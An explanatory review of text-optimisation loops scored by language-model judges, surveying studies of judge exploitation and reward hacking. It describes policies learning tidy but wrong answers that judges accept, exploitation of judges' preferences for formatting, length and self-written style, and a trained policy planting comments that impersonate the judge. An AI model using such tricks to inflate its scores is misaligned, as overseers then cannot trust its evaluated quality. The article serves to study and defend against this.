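# Optimising text against a language-model judge when there is no ground truth

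## How a text-optimisation loop works, and what changes when a language model gives the score

A text-optimisation loop improves a text by trial and error. A large language model, called the proposer, rewrites the text, the loop scores the new version, and the next rewrite starts from versions that have scored well so far. The text can be a prompt (the standing instructions that a language model receives before each task), a computer program, a drawing expressed as code, or an essay. The loop does not change the models' weights (the numbers set by training). This keeps computing costs low, since a few hundred trials can be enough, and allows the method to work on commercial models whose weights are inaccessible outside the company.

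The loop depends on a score. For some tasks a short program can compute it, for example by running tests on code. No short program can score a legal summary or a short story, so developers commonly have a second language model, the judge, rate the output and use its rating as the score. Some of the resulting gain in score may come from better work and some from judge exploitation, meaning gain that comes from the judge's mistakes.

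### One loop, step by step

GEPA (short for Genetic-Pareto) is an open-source loop for optimising prompts. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues tested it on mathematics, question answering and other tasks in *GEPA* (2025). Suppose the aim is a better prompt for problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers. The user supplies a starting prompt, a set of past problems, a scoring function and a budget of rollouts, each of which is one scored attempt at one problem. GEPA splits the problems into two sets, one to produce feedback for the proposer and the other only to compare candidate prompts. It begins by scoring the starting prompt on every problem in the comparison set.

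Each round then starts by choosing a parent prompt. A search that always picks the prompt with the highest average score tends to get stuck refining one idea. GEPA instead keeps every prompt that has the best score on at least one problem, drops any that another prompt matches or beats on every problem, and picks a parent at random, with better odds for prompts that lead on more problems. On four benchmarks with the small model Qwen3 8B, this rule raised the average score by 12.4 points over the starting prompts, compared with 6.1 points for always picking the top scorer.

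The loop runs the parent prompt on a small batch of problems and records the model's reasoning, its answers, the scores, and any text the scoring function produced, such as a compiler's error message or a list of failed criteria. The proposer uses this record to diagnose the failures and write a revised prompt. If the revised prompt has a higher average score than its parent on the same batch, GEPA scores it on the whole comparison set and adds it to the pool. Otherwise, GEPA discards it. The loop stops when the budget runs out and returns the prompt with the best average on the comparison set. On IFBench, a test of instruction following, GEPA brought Qwen3 8B to 38.6% with 678 rollouts, while a standard method of training the weights reached 35.9% with 24,000.

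In May 2026 much the same team extended the method to any text. In *optimize_anything* (Agrawal, Lee and colleagues, 2026), the user supplies little more than an evaluator, which is a function that gives a text a numerical score, and either a starting text or a sentence describing the goal. The evaluator can also return "side information", the paper's term for any diagnostic that shows the proposer why a version failed. On one prompt-optimisation task, the loop needed about 100 rollouts to reach a validation score of 0.80 when the evaluator returned sub-scores for separate aspects, and about 600 when it returned only a total. When the loop had side information, 40% of the programs it wrote for graphics chips ran at least a tenth faster than the standard version, and none did when it had no side information.

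Text-optimisation loops have produced large gains on tasks that a program can score. An agent for the ARC-AGI visual puzzles, starting from ten lines of code, went from 32.5% to 89.5% on unseen puzzles. A routing algorithm cut the cost of moving data between clouds by 40%. A better prompt took GPT-4.1 mini from 46.7% to 60.0% on the 2025 AIME. In these tasks, the program checks whether the puzzle grid matches, calculates the price of the route, or checks whether the answer equals the known integer. However long the loop optimises against such a score, the result is mostly what the user wanted.

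### Putting a judge in the scorer's place

The evaluator does not have to be that kind of program. GEPA's project page states, "If you can measure it, you can optimize it," and a call to a language model that returns a number between 0 and 100 counts as measuring. Such a call is tempting in two situations. The first is open-ended work, such as writing a prompt for answering customers' complaints, where there is no answer key. The second is software, where tests show that a function returns the right values but not whether the next programmer will understand it or whether the design will survive a change of requirements.

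Scorers differ in how much they leave to judgement. A programmatic check for an AIME problem compares the last line of the output with the stored answer. Persuasive writing can't affect the result, but the check may wrongly reject "204 minutes" where the key has "204". A judge with a reference answer decides whether the output agrees with the key. It can accept "204 minutes", and a persuasive derivation of the wrong number has little effect on its verdict. A reference-free judge, the only kind of judge available for unverifiable tasks, receives only the task, the output and perhaps a rubric (the written criteria it is told to apply). It has to decide whether the work is right without an answer to compare against, and where it could not have done the task itself, its score depends heavily on how the work looks. Commit-first judging tries to give such a judge a reference by having it commit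 to its own answer before comparing that answer with the output.

*optimize_anything* contains one experiment of this sort. The loop wrote code for pictures, including one of a pelican riding a bicycle, and a model that can read images rated one visual aspect at a time from 0 to 100. The pelican's score rose from 0.33 for a single unoptimised attempt to 0.73. As an independent check, Agrawal and colleagues asked five people to compare the pictures, and all five preferred the optimised ones for all four subjects. So optimising against a judge's scores can produce real improvement. But the comparison covered only the first and last pictures, so it doesn't rule out that the pictures were even better halfway through.

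### True reward, judge reward and the gap between them

That last possibility needs a definition. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, sets out the notation. Let x be a task and y an output. Let π be the policy, here meaning the whole system that produces outputs: the model with its prompt and any step that chooses among drafts. R(x, y) is the true worth of the output and R̂(x, y) is the judge's score. Averaging over tasks and outputs gives the two quantities that matter:

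J(π) = E[R(x, y)], the true reward, and Ĵ(π) = E[R̂(x, y)], the judge reward.

The gap is g(π) = Ĵ(π) − J(π), which makes sense only if both rewards use the same scale. Overoptimisation occurs between step t and step t+1 of a loop when

Ĵ(πₜ₊₁) > Ĵ(πₜ) while J(πₜ₊₁) < J(πₜ).

The judge's score, Ĵ, rises while the actual quality of the work, J, falls. Judge exploitation is a broader term that also covers loops that raise Ĵ through the judge's errors without changing J. In practice nobody observes J directly. Researchers estimate it with an independent check, such as known answers, hidden tests or expert readers, so the finding is only as reliable as that check.

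A constant gap between the judge's score and the true reward does not change which versions the loop keeps. If the judge adds two points to every score, so that R̂ = R + 2, every comparison between two versions comes out as it would under the true reward, and the gap stays at 2 throughout. Wahi therefore suggests reporting g(π) − g(π₀), the growth of the gap since the starting policy π₀, alongside J and Ĵ. Errors cause trouble when they are larger for some outputs than for others and the optimiser can produce more of the overrated ones.

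### A worked example

Best-of-n selection, the simplest optimiser, draws n drafts and returns the one with the highest score. Suppose 30% of a proposer's drafts are correct, and the judge gives each of these an 8. Another 60% are plainly wrong and get a 4. The remaining 10% are wrong but plausible and get a 9.

The procedure returns a plainly wrong draft only if all n drafts are plainly wrong, which has probability 0.6ⁿ. It returns a correct draft if no draft is plausible but wrong (probability 0.9ⁿ) and the drafts are not all plainly wrong. The probability of a correct result is therefore 0.9ⁿ − 0.6ⁿ, and the mean judge score is 9 − 0.9ⁿ − 4 × 0.6ⁿ.

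| Drafts (n) | Correct | Plausible but wrong | Plainly wrong | Mean judge score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 5.7 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.19 | 0.36 | 6.8 |
| 4 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 0.13 | 7.8 |
| 8 | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.02 | 8.5 |
| 16 | 0.19 | 0.81 | 0.00 | 8.8 |

With up to four drafts, selection helps by removing the plainly wrong ones, and the share of correct results rises from 30% to 53%. After that, few plainly wrong drafts remain, and adding more drafts mainly raises the chance of including a wrong one that looks correct. At sixteen drafts the user does worse than with no selection, even though the judge's score has risen throughout. Dividing the judge's score by ten puts it on the same scale as the share of correct results. The gap between the two is then 0.27 at the start, 0.26 at four drafts and 0.70 at sixteen, so tracking it over the first four drafts would not have revealed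 the problem.

The judge in this example is fairly good by ordinary standards. Given a random pair of drafts, one correct and one incorrect, it picks the correct one 86% of the time. Its errors all involve one draft in ten. If it had scored those drafts 7 instead of 9, the chance of a correct result at sixteen drafts would have been 99.7%. A type of error can therefore be too rare to hurt a judge's accuracy on a validation set and still determine what an optimiser returns. *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports a related problem. A lenient judge looks accurate on a test set of mostly valid outputs while missing the errors, so Google recommends agreement measures that correct for chance.

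Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, study this pattern in general. They compare it to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is likely to be the one who overestimated the item most. They call the point beyond which true reward falls the hacking threshold, which is n = 4 in the example. They prove that, under certain conditions on the method, which best-of-n meets, true reward has at most one turning point as selection becomes stronger. It can therefore rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall throughout. Their abstract calls the rise and fall inevitable, but the theorem also allows true reward to keep rising. They also give an algorithm for finding the threshold, but it needs a sample of outputs with both proxy and true scores. Someone with an unverifiable task would first have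 to pay human experts for the true scores.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton described this rise and fall in language-model training in 2023. There, the score came from reward models, which are networks trained to predict human preferences. A prompted judge is a newer kind of scorer with the same role.

### Weights, selection and persistent text

Optimisation pressure can act in three places. Training changes the model's weights. Best-of-n sampling leaves the model unchanged and selects which of its outputs reaches the user. A loop such as GEPA changes the prompt, which shapes every later output. Wahi compares the three and gives reasons for not ranking them by danger.

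Selection is the easiest to analyse, because every output it returns is one the model would have produced anyway. The usual measure of how far selection shifts the output distribution is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they part. Beirami and colleagues proved a ceiling for best-of-n:

KL(best-of-n ‖ base) ≤ log n − (n − 1)/n.

With natural logarithms, that is 0.64 for four drafts, 1.84 for sixteen and only 5.9 for a thousand. Limiting the divergence also limits how much the gap can grow. If the judge's error R̂ − R always lies within an interval of width M, the gap changes by at most M√(KL/2). This bound is loose. In the worked example, the true divergence at sixteen drafts is 1.62 and M is 1.1, so the gap could widen by at most 0.99. It actually widens by 0.43, which was still enough to ruin the results.

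The distance optimisation moves the outputs is a poor guide to harm, because harm depends on which outputs the judge misscores. Restricting an optimiser protects only against errors in outputs it cannot reach. Wahi illustrates this with a toy model of five possible outputs and an average true reward of 0.31 before optimisation. When the judge overrates two rare, poor outputs, best-of-n first raises true reward to about 0.68 and then lowers it towards 0.10. A simplified mathematical model of prompt editing, which can shift the outputs in only one fixed way and by a limited amount, cannot fully reach the rare outputs and ends at 0.60. This ranking no longer holds when the judge instead overrates the most common output, which is worthless. Best-of-n then lowers true reward from the start, and the prompt-editing model ends with a true reward of 0.04 and a judge score of 0.87.

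Training the weights is the most flexible of the three. It can make routine a behaviour that the original model would hardly ever have shown, and the result is hard to inspect. Persistent text falls between the other two. No useful formula predicts an edit's effect from its size, since one added line can transform a model's behaviour and a page of additions can do nothing. An exploit that gets into a shared prompt affects every later task, as happened with a contract-review prompt that raised its score by copying the judge's vocabulary. But anyone can read a prompt, compare it with an earlier version and restore that version.

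A text-optimisation loop puts pressure on the judge in two ways. It selects by score, as best-of-n does, and it shows the proposer the side information. A compiler's side information lists faults in the code, whereas a judge's describes what that particular judge rewards and penalises, and the proposer reading it is a model that is good at following instructions. The features that made *optimize_anything* fast with accurate scorers ought to make it equally fast at finding a judge's weaknesses. The effects also compound across stages. A prompt makes an exploit common, selection makes it more common still, and if a developer later trains a model on the selected outputs, the model learns the exploit.

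### Why a judge is easier to exploit than a program

A scoring program can also miss flaws. For example, a test suite that never measures memory use will accept a program that wastes memory. But the properties the tests do check are hard to fake. A language-model judge can be wrong even about the quality it was asked to assess, and because it reads the text being optimised, every word the proposer adds can affect the score.

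Another GEPA experiment shows how much odd wording can affect a language model. Agrawal and colleagues reversed the sign of the score, so that the loop looked for harmless-seeming additions that made a model fail. It found a prompt that mixed the normal instructions with trivia about honey, the Nile and the sleep of dolphins. With this prompt, GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on the AIME dropped from 76% to 10%, largely because the model ended its responses with the placeholder from the formatting instruction instead of the answer. The model was solving problems rather than grading them, but a judge is also a language model and could be affected in a similar way.

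Most exploitation is simpler than this, because judges have steady preferences about presentation. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five models from 2024 and 2025 pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and one with headings and bullet points. He scored each judge by the share of verdicts for the formatted version minus the share for the plain one, so 0 means no preference. GPT-4o scored 0.10, Llama 3.3 scored 0.40, and Claude Sonnet 4 and two Gemini models scored between 0.68 and 0.76. Two human readers of a sample of 30 pairs chose the formatted version 57% of the time, while four of the judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. Two readers are few, but the difference is large. A loop can gain from this preference on every task by adding a single line to the prompt that asks for headings.

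Apparent richness of content has a similar effect. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) studies judges that compare answers to questions about images and tend to favour the one that sounds more informative. The judges were right more than 65% of the time on a test set where the more informative-sounding answer was the wrong one in 32% of pairs. When the researchers raised that share to 50%, accuracy fell almost to chance. An optimiser also raises the share of these misleading cases, even though nobody has chosen to do so.

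Judges differ in how much they favour longer answers. Soumik also padded answers with filler that added no facts. On the same kind of scale, Llama 3.3 favoured the padded version by 0.44 and Gemini 2.5 Pro by 0.40, GPT-4o showed no preference, and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly favoured the unpadded version (−0.12). In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight newer models, among them GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answer 620 questions from practising doctors and rank one another's answers. An answer twice as long ranked 1.31 places higher out of eight. Some of that may be deserved, since a longer medical answer can be more complete, but the physicians' review that could settle this was unfinished. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) found that the relation between length and judges' accuracy varies by dataset. Over hundreds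 of rollouts, a loop can find and exploit its particular judge's preferences.

Position bias, a preference for whichever answer comes first or second, arises only when the judge compares two texts side by side. Soumik found almost none (at most 0.04) when he showed judges two identical answers and allowed them to call a tie, but when the answers differ, swapping their order often changes the winner. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reported inconsistent verdicts at rates of 25% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 44% for the small Qwen3-4B. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) recorded reversals in 55% of pairs for a panel of older open-weight judges. The effect also varies greatly by model. *BayesJudge* (2026) found a negligible effect for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and a strong preference for the second answer in Claude Haiku 4.5. Reversals are concentrated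 in pairs where the judge's verdict is already uncertain. In *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026), four judges matched the reference verdict on 60–69% of the pairs where order made no difference, and on 47–51% of the pairs where it did.

Position bias is the least worrying of these biases for a text-optimisation loop, because the proposer cannot change its text's position by rewriting it, and running each comparison in both orders cancels the preference. The bias does matter if the loop always shows the current best text first and the challenger second. A judge that favours the second position will then repeatedly accept revisions that don't improve the text.

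Judges also tend to favour their own answers and those of related models. Ansari and colleagues compared the rank a model gave its own answer with the average rank the seven other judges gave that same answer. All eight models favoured themselves, by 1.22 places on average, with a range from 0.32 to 2.94. They did so even when they weren't told which model wrote each answer, and telling them made the effect slightly smaller. Two models from the same company showed a similar preference of 1.27 places for their family's answers, but that figure includes each model's ranking of its own answers. Awuni and colleagues excluded judges' assessments of their own answers and still found that judges gave their own family 6.7 percentage points more support. The judges found text from their own family easier to predict, and controlling for this reduced the effect by 61%.

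*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026), however, describes self-preference as real but small, uneven and due mostly to style. It cites a study by Yang and colleagues in which eight of twenty judges favoured their own answers on pairs of equal quality and nine marked them down.

If one model writes every version in the loop, a judge's bonus for that model's family is a constant error. It raises every score equally, so it doesn't change the ranking. The error becomes directional when several models compete as proposers, or when some versions read more like the judge's own prose than others. A proposer that revises on the judge's written advice can easily drift toward that style.

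## Judges that accept convincing wrong solutions to mathematics problems

True scores are hard to obtain on an unverifiable task, so many controlled experiments use mathematics problems with known answers and withhold the answers from the judge. The judge reads a problem and a solution, as it would read a legal summary, and decides whether the solution is right. Training uses only these verdicts. As an independent check, a short program compares each final answer with the answer key.

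Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, point out that in practice anyone who had the answer key would train on it directly. (RLAIF, reinforcement learning from AI feedback, is training on a judge's scores.) They pretend not to have it, which lets them measure the true reward J almost exactly. However, mathematics may be a lenient test. A judge can in principle work out a mathematics problem itself, but Kenton and colleagues expect that persuasive but unsound work may be much harder to detect in subjective fields.

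Most of these experiments train the policy's weights. Unlike GEPA's proposer, the policy doesn't receive the judge's comments, so it can learn about the judge's weaknesses only from the scores.

### Self-play on grade-school problems

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems with whole-number answers. The model judged its own work, an arrangement called self-play. In each round, it wrote four answers to each of 128 training questions. It then scored each answer from 0 to 1 based on the question, the working and the final answer, and accepted those that scored 0.5 or more. Zhou paired accepted answers with rejected answers to the same question and trained the model to prefer the accepted ones. Each run had two rounds, and the results are averages of three runs on the 1,319 test questions.

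The judge's pass rate, the share of answers it accepts, rose from 0.72 to 0.94, while accuracy went from 0.209 to 0.202, which is no real change. This is judge exploitation without overoptimisation, because the judge accepted more wrong answers but the answers did not become meaningfully less accurate.

Much of the final gap of 0.74 existed before training. The judge initially accepted 72% of answers when 21% were right, a gap of 0.51, so self-play added about 0.23. That is still a large increase for two short rounds, and it came from the judge accepting more wrong answers. In the run that Zhou reports in most detail, the false-positive rate rose from 0.65 to 0.91, while the judge accepted about 96% of correct answers both before and after training.

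Since the policy and the judge were the same model, training could have made the judge more lenient without making the answers more convincing. Zhou tested this on 128 questions by giving the original, untrained judge the wrong answers from before and after training. It accepted 65% of the earlier answers and 89% of the later ones, so the answers themselves had changed. The wrong answers it accepted were tidily laid out but contained arithmetic errors. They were also shorter on average than before, which rules out a simple preference for length. In another control, Zhou rewarded agreement with the answer key and kept everything else the same. The gap moved by less than 0.01 and accuracy rose by 0.03.

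Other judges also accepted many of the same wrong answers. The false-positive rate rose from 0.48 to 0.57 for Llama-3.1-8B, from 0.76 to 0.92 for Gemma-3-12B, and from 0.57 to 0.77 for Qwen3-14B, a larger relative of the policy. Because the judges shared many errors, a panel that accepted an answer only if the Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma judges all accepted it still passed 55% of the wrong answers, even in the mildest of the three runs. Zhou then used the panel's unanimous verdict as the training reward, and the share of the policy's wrong answers that passed the panel rose from 41% to 73%. The false-positive rate of Qwen3-14B, which wasn't used in that reward, also rose on the new answers, from 0.56 to 0.85.

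### A ceiling on the gap

Zhou's explanation is that a judge shown an answer scores its plausibility, meaning how much it looks like a correct answer, and that this is easier to satisfy than correctness. How much damage that can do depends on how many wrong answers there are to accept. Let a be the policy's accuracy, TPR the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, and FPR its false-positive rate. The pass rate is

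p = a × TPR + (1 − a) × FPR.

Subtracting a from both sides gives the gap:

p − a = (1 − a) × FPR − a × (1 − TPR).

The first term on the right is the share of all answers that are wrong but accepted, and the second is the share that are correct but rejected. Since FPR is at most 1 and the second term can only reduce the gap, the gap is at most 1 − a. At an accuracy of 0.20, this ceiling is 0.80, and Zhou observed a gap of 0.94 − 0.20 = 0.74. The table gives unrounded figures for four settings, with ceilings based on accuracy before training. GSM-Plus is a variant of GSM8K, and TruthfulQA consists of factual questions.

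| Setting | Accuracy before training | Ceiling | Observed gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K, reasoning suppressed | 0.209 | 0.791 | 0.735 |
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K, reasoning suppressed | 0.320 | 0.680 | 0.620 |
| Qwen3-4B, GSM-Plus, reasoning allowed | 0.836 | 0.164 | 0.086 |
| Qwen3-4B, TruthfulQA | 0.893 | 0.107 | −0.041 |

When a is the current accuracy, the bound follows from arithmetic, because a judge cannot accept more than 100% of answers. No experiment could violate it, although Zhou calls it falsifiable. The version in the table can fail, because it assumes that training does not change accuracy. How close the gap comes to the bound is more informative. In the first two rows the gap is more than nine tenths of the maximum, and in the third it is about half. On TruthfulQA, the judge was slightly too harsh. Low accuracy allows a large gap but does not guarantee one. On the harder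 levels of MATH, a set of competition problems, Qwen3-4B with ordinary reasoning solved 64%, which allows a gap of up to 0.36, but the gap before any training was 0.09.

### Recomputing and committing first

A judge told to solve the problem itself can still accept most wrong answers. Zhou's ordinary judge prompt already included this instruction. A stronger prompt told the judge to work out its own solution before scoring and to reject the answer when uncertain, though the judge could still see the policy's answer. On the 128-question sample, the stronger prompt lowered the false-positive rate after self-play from 0.89 to 0.719.

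Commit-first judging also shows the judge the policy's answer, but the judge must first write its own answer in machine-readable form. The policy's answer passes only if it matches the judge's. With the same model as judge, the false-positive rate fell to 0.012. Hiding the policy's answer altogether worked equally well, with false-positive rates on the full test set of 0.012 before self-play and 0.010 after. A Llama-3.1-8B judge improved in the same way, with the difference between the shares of correct and wrong answers it accepted rising from 0.08 to 0.91.

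The judge solved 93% of these problems when it worked alone, an error rate of about 0.07. If it reaches its own answer independently, it can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake, so its false-positive rate cannot exceed its error rate. The recomputing judge's false-positive rate was 0.719, about ten times that limit, so its solution must have depended on the answer it was shown. From the excess of 0.649, Zhou calculates that if the judge followed its instructions at all, at least 2 × 0.649² = 0.84 nats, or 1.2 bits, of information leaked from the displayed answer into the judge's own.

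Zhou attributes the improvement to having the judge commit to an answer first. But the procedure also makes the verdict depend on whether the judge's answer matches the policy's. A judge that recomputes the answer can get a different result and still accept the policy's, whereas commit-first judging rejects any mismatch.

Zhou also trained the policy on rewards from the blind version, in which the judge solves the problem without seeing the policy's answer. Over three runs, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. The reward therefore prevented exploitation, but the policy's accuracy stayed flat.

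The method was the most effective defence in these experiments, but it works only if the judge can solve the task and the answer is short enough to match. If the judge's own answer is wrong, its verdicts carry the same error, as Gozel (2026) found with code in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*. The method is hardest to apply to the tasks that most need a judge, such as writing a short story or reviewing a contract, because they have no single answer to commit to. Zhou suggests that a judge might commit to a rubric or executable tests instead, but leaves this to future work.

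### How much depends on suppressed reasoning

The accuracy of 0.20 is artificially low because Zhou switched off the policy's thinking mode and told it to return only a short structured record with a final answer and a trace of its working. When Zhou let the policies reason step by step, they solved 76% to 88% of problems, and the gap after self-play shrank to between 0.086 and 0.125. Anyone training a current model on grade-school mathematics would see the smaller gap.

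Zhou defends the restriction as a way to lower accuracy while keeping the task and the judge fixed, arguing that a harder task would expose a policy in the same way. Experiments without any training give this some support. Ministral-3-8B wrote 16 solutions to each of 30 problems from the 2024 AIME, then chose among them using its own verdicts. The pass rate of the chosen solutions exceeded their accuracy by 0.35, but the set of problems was small and about a third of all the model's outputs had no readable final answer. On programming problems, a small Qwen policy reasoned normally and about 30% of its programs were correct. The gap there was 0.28 before any selection. Both gaps are serious, but the programming gap is well below 0.70, the largest possible at that accuracy.

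Exploitation did not always appear, even with suppressed reasoning. Zhou repeated the self-play experiment five times with Gemma-3-12B as both policy and judge. In three runs the pass rate rose from about 0.65 to between 0.81 and 0.86 with no change in accuracy, and in the other two it did not rise. Blind solving again kept the false-positive rate near 0.005. In these runs, however, the ordinary judge had 256 tokens (word fragments) for its verdict, while the blind solver had 2,048 and could reason at length, which may explain some of the difference.

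Zhou's result therefore applies to policies that get most of their problems wrong, and the figure of 0.74 is an extreme case. Such policies aren't rare, since people often optimise a model on work it cannot yet do well.

### Ordinary worked solutions and separate judges

In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to write normal worked solutions. The judge was a separate, frozen model, meaning that training never changed it. Before this training, the policies (the models being trained) solved 33% and 61% of 200 held-out GSM8K problems. The judge assessed whether the final answer was correct, and the reward depended on how much more probable it made "Yes" than "No". Training used GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which samples several solutions to the same problem, here eight, and reinforces those that score above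 the group's average.

Wang tested 12 policy–judge pairs, with two to four runs for each. Average held-out accuracy never rose more than 0.04 above its starting point in any pair. The judge's acceptance of the same held-out answers rose in all 11 pairs where he recorded it. The table shows seven pairs after 150 training steps. Its last column measures the depth of exploitation late in training, where 0 means the judge accepts wrong answers no more often than at the start and 1 means it accepts all of them.

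| Judge | Policy | Accuracy, start → end | Share accepted, start → end | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 1B | 0.5B | 0.33 → 0.02 | 0.62 → 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.5B | 0.33 → 0.09 | 0.68 → 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.5B | 0.33 → 0.25 | 0.57 → 0.91 | 0.82 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.5B | 0.33 → 0.33 | 0.47 → 0.58 | 0.37 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1.5B | 0.61 → 0.43 | 0.78 → 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 1.5B | 0.61 → 0.59 | 0.69 → 0.90 | 0.65 |
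| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.5B | 0.61 → 0.61 | 0.66 → 0.78 | 0.41 |

Policies trained against the weakest judges collapsed in accuracy. By the end, the OLMo-2 1B judge accepted practically everything from a policy that was right 2% of the time. The gap between acceptance rate and accuracy was 0.98, far above the ceiling of 0.67 implied by the policy's accuracy before training. This result contradicts Zhou's assumption that optimisation leaves accuracy unchanged, which held for self-play on Qwen3.

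Accuracy could also have stayed flat because the training recipe was too weak to improve it. To check this, Wang repeated the training with the answer key as the reward and tested the resulting policies on 500 held-out problems. The larger policy's accuracy rose by 0.054 (95% interval 0.013 to 0.096), so the judge's reward was the reason it had not improved before. The smaller policy gained 0.022, with an interval that includes zero, so the judge may not have caused its earlier failure to improve.

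During training with the 3B judge, the share of the larger policy's sampled solutions that were correct rose from 51% to 74%. The policy was mostly learning to stray less often, when sampling at random, from the answer it already favoured. On the held-out problems, its accuracy when sampling rose by 23 percentage points in the first 50 steps. When Wang removed the randomness by having it choose the most likely word at each step, the gain was 3.5 points, which is within the noise. The answer-key runs showed the same pattern at that stage, so the early rise in training accuracy does not show whether the judge is sound.

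The wrong solutions that the judges accepted looked like ordinary homework, with no strange wording or padding, and were no longer than the rejected ones. In one problem, Randy drew 5 pictures, Peter drew 3 more than Randy, and Quincy drew 20 more than Peter. The larger policy correctly found 5, 8 and 28 but added them up to 31 instead of 41. The 7B judge, the strongest Qwen judge Wang used, accepted the solution with a score of 0.82. Wang and an AI agent read 220 accepted solutions that the program had marked wrong. In 127 the policy had used the wrong method, such as missing a step or choosing a wrong operation, in 54 it had made an arithmetic slip, and in 28 it had misread a quantity.

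### The judge's accuracy or the capability gap

Researchers disagree about what makes a judge exploitable. Kenton and colleagues write that exploitation "worsens precisely when the judge is weaker than the policy". On this account, any frozen judge will fail as the policy overtakes it. The alternative view is that exploitation depends on the judge's accuracy, whatever the policy's level. An accurate judge would then remain useful as the policy improves, and an inaccurate one would be unsafe even with a much weaker policy.

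Kenton and colleagues trained a policy model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition problems similar to the AIME's, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a frozen judge. The judge could solve about two thirds of the problems. The policy began slightly below that level and soon passed it. Held-out accuracy rose at first and then fell while the judge's reward kept rising, so this run shows overoptimisation in the strict sense. The exploits were much cruder than those in Wang's runs. The policy inserted comments that impersonated the judge or another participant. These comments appeared in about 90% of solutions by 30% of the way through training and in nearly all by 60%. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 over the same run. The researchers had told the policy in its prompt that it had to convince a judge, which may have made such tricks easier to find.

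When the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its written response to fewer than fifty words, the policy exploited it faster. Both the capability-gap account and the other account predict this result, because weakening the judge while the policy stays the same both lowers the judge's accuracy and widens the gap. Distinguishing between the accounts requires pairs of judge and policy for which they make different predictions.

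Wang chose two such comparisons in advance. He measured a judge's accuracy by its AUC, the chance that it scores a random correct solution above a random wrong one, and defined the gap as the judge's AUC minus the policy's accuracy, both converted to log-odds. In one comparison, the gap was 2.40 for the 3B judge with the small policy and 1.49 for the 7B judge with the large policy. If a larger gap protects a judge, the 3B judge should have taken at least as long to reach a depth of 0.5, but it took about 26 steps and the 7B judge took about 90. In the other comparison, the 1.5B judge with the small policy had the larger gap but reached that depth in 19 steps, against 37 for the 3B judge with the large policy. Both results contradict what the capability-gap account predicts about speed.

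Across all 12 pairs, the depth of exploitation was lower where the judge's AUC was higher, with a rank correlation of −0.69 (95% interval −0.94 to −0.14). The correlation between depth and Wang's gap was weaker, at −0.30, and its interval includes zero. Depth therefore seems more closely related to AUC than to the gap, but the interval for the difference between the two correlations also reaches zero. Neither measure's correlation with the speed of exploitation is distinguishable from zero. More runs of the same pairs would not show which measure is the better predictor, because for a given policy the gap is the judge's AUC in log-odds minus a constant, so both measures rank the judges in the same order. They can differ only in comparisons between policies, and the study has two policies.

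The most direct test of the capability-gap account is to hold the judge fixed and change the policy, and the results are mixed. The 7B judge reached a depth of 0.5 sooner with the larger policy, as the account predicts, but it reached 0.3 at nearly the same time with both policies. The 3B judge lasted slightly longer with the larger policy than with the smaller one.

Wang's data also include little evidence on the situation that concerns Kenton and colleagues, in which the policy is stronger than the judge. In 11 of the 12 pairs, the judge was at least as large as the policy. The exception paired Qwen3-0.6B as judge with the 1.5B policy, and that judge solved about as many of the problems as the policy did (58.5% against 61%). It reached a depth of 0.3 after 18 steps, compared with 17 for the 1.5B judge. Both ended with a depth close to 1, so a larger effect could not have been seen. The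 smaller judge also came from a different model family. The 12 pairs show that a judge much stronger than the policy can still be thoroughly exploited, but they cannot show what happens when the policy is much stronger than the judge.

AUC is also an incomplete guide. With the same small policy and judges of 7 to 8 billion parameters, the depth was 0.37 for Qwen, 0.67 for Llama and 0.85 for OLMo, although the Llama and OLMo judges had nearly equal AUCs (0.84 and 0.83). *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) reports that four judges with similar accuracy before training performed differently once training began, and that the more capable ones tended to be more robust.

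Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, offer a reason why an average fails to predict exploitation. Their judges could see the correct answer but still accepted certain empty or evasive responses, which the researchers planted at different rates in the policy's early training data. In all 12 main runs where exploitation occurred, the policy first exploited the flaw with the highest product of two rates: how often the policy produced the response and how often the judge accepted it. A judge's overall accuracy predicted little, and the more accurate of two related judges was exploited in more runs. Exploitation occurred only on hard problems, where correct answers are rare and an accepted fake earns an unusually large reward. Zhou likewise found that policies with low accuracy are the exposed ones. The results also suggest that both sides of the dispute rely on measures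 that are too coarse. Because the researchers planted the responses, their experiment doesn't show how often policies would find them unaided.

### Training with an opposing critic

Kenton and colleagues propose debate as a remedy. The same model plays two roles, first writing a solution as the solver and then, with a different prompt, arguing as the critic that the solution is wrong. The judge reads both and votes eight times on whether the final answer is correct. The solver's reward is the share of votes that accept the solution, r, and the critic's is 1 − r, so training improves both roles at once. After training, only the solver is used. The critic is meant to improve along with the solver, so that the judge gets better help as its task becomes harder.

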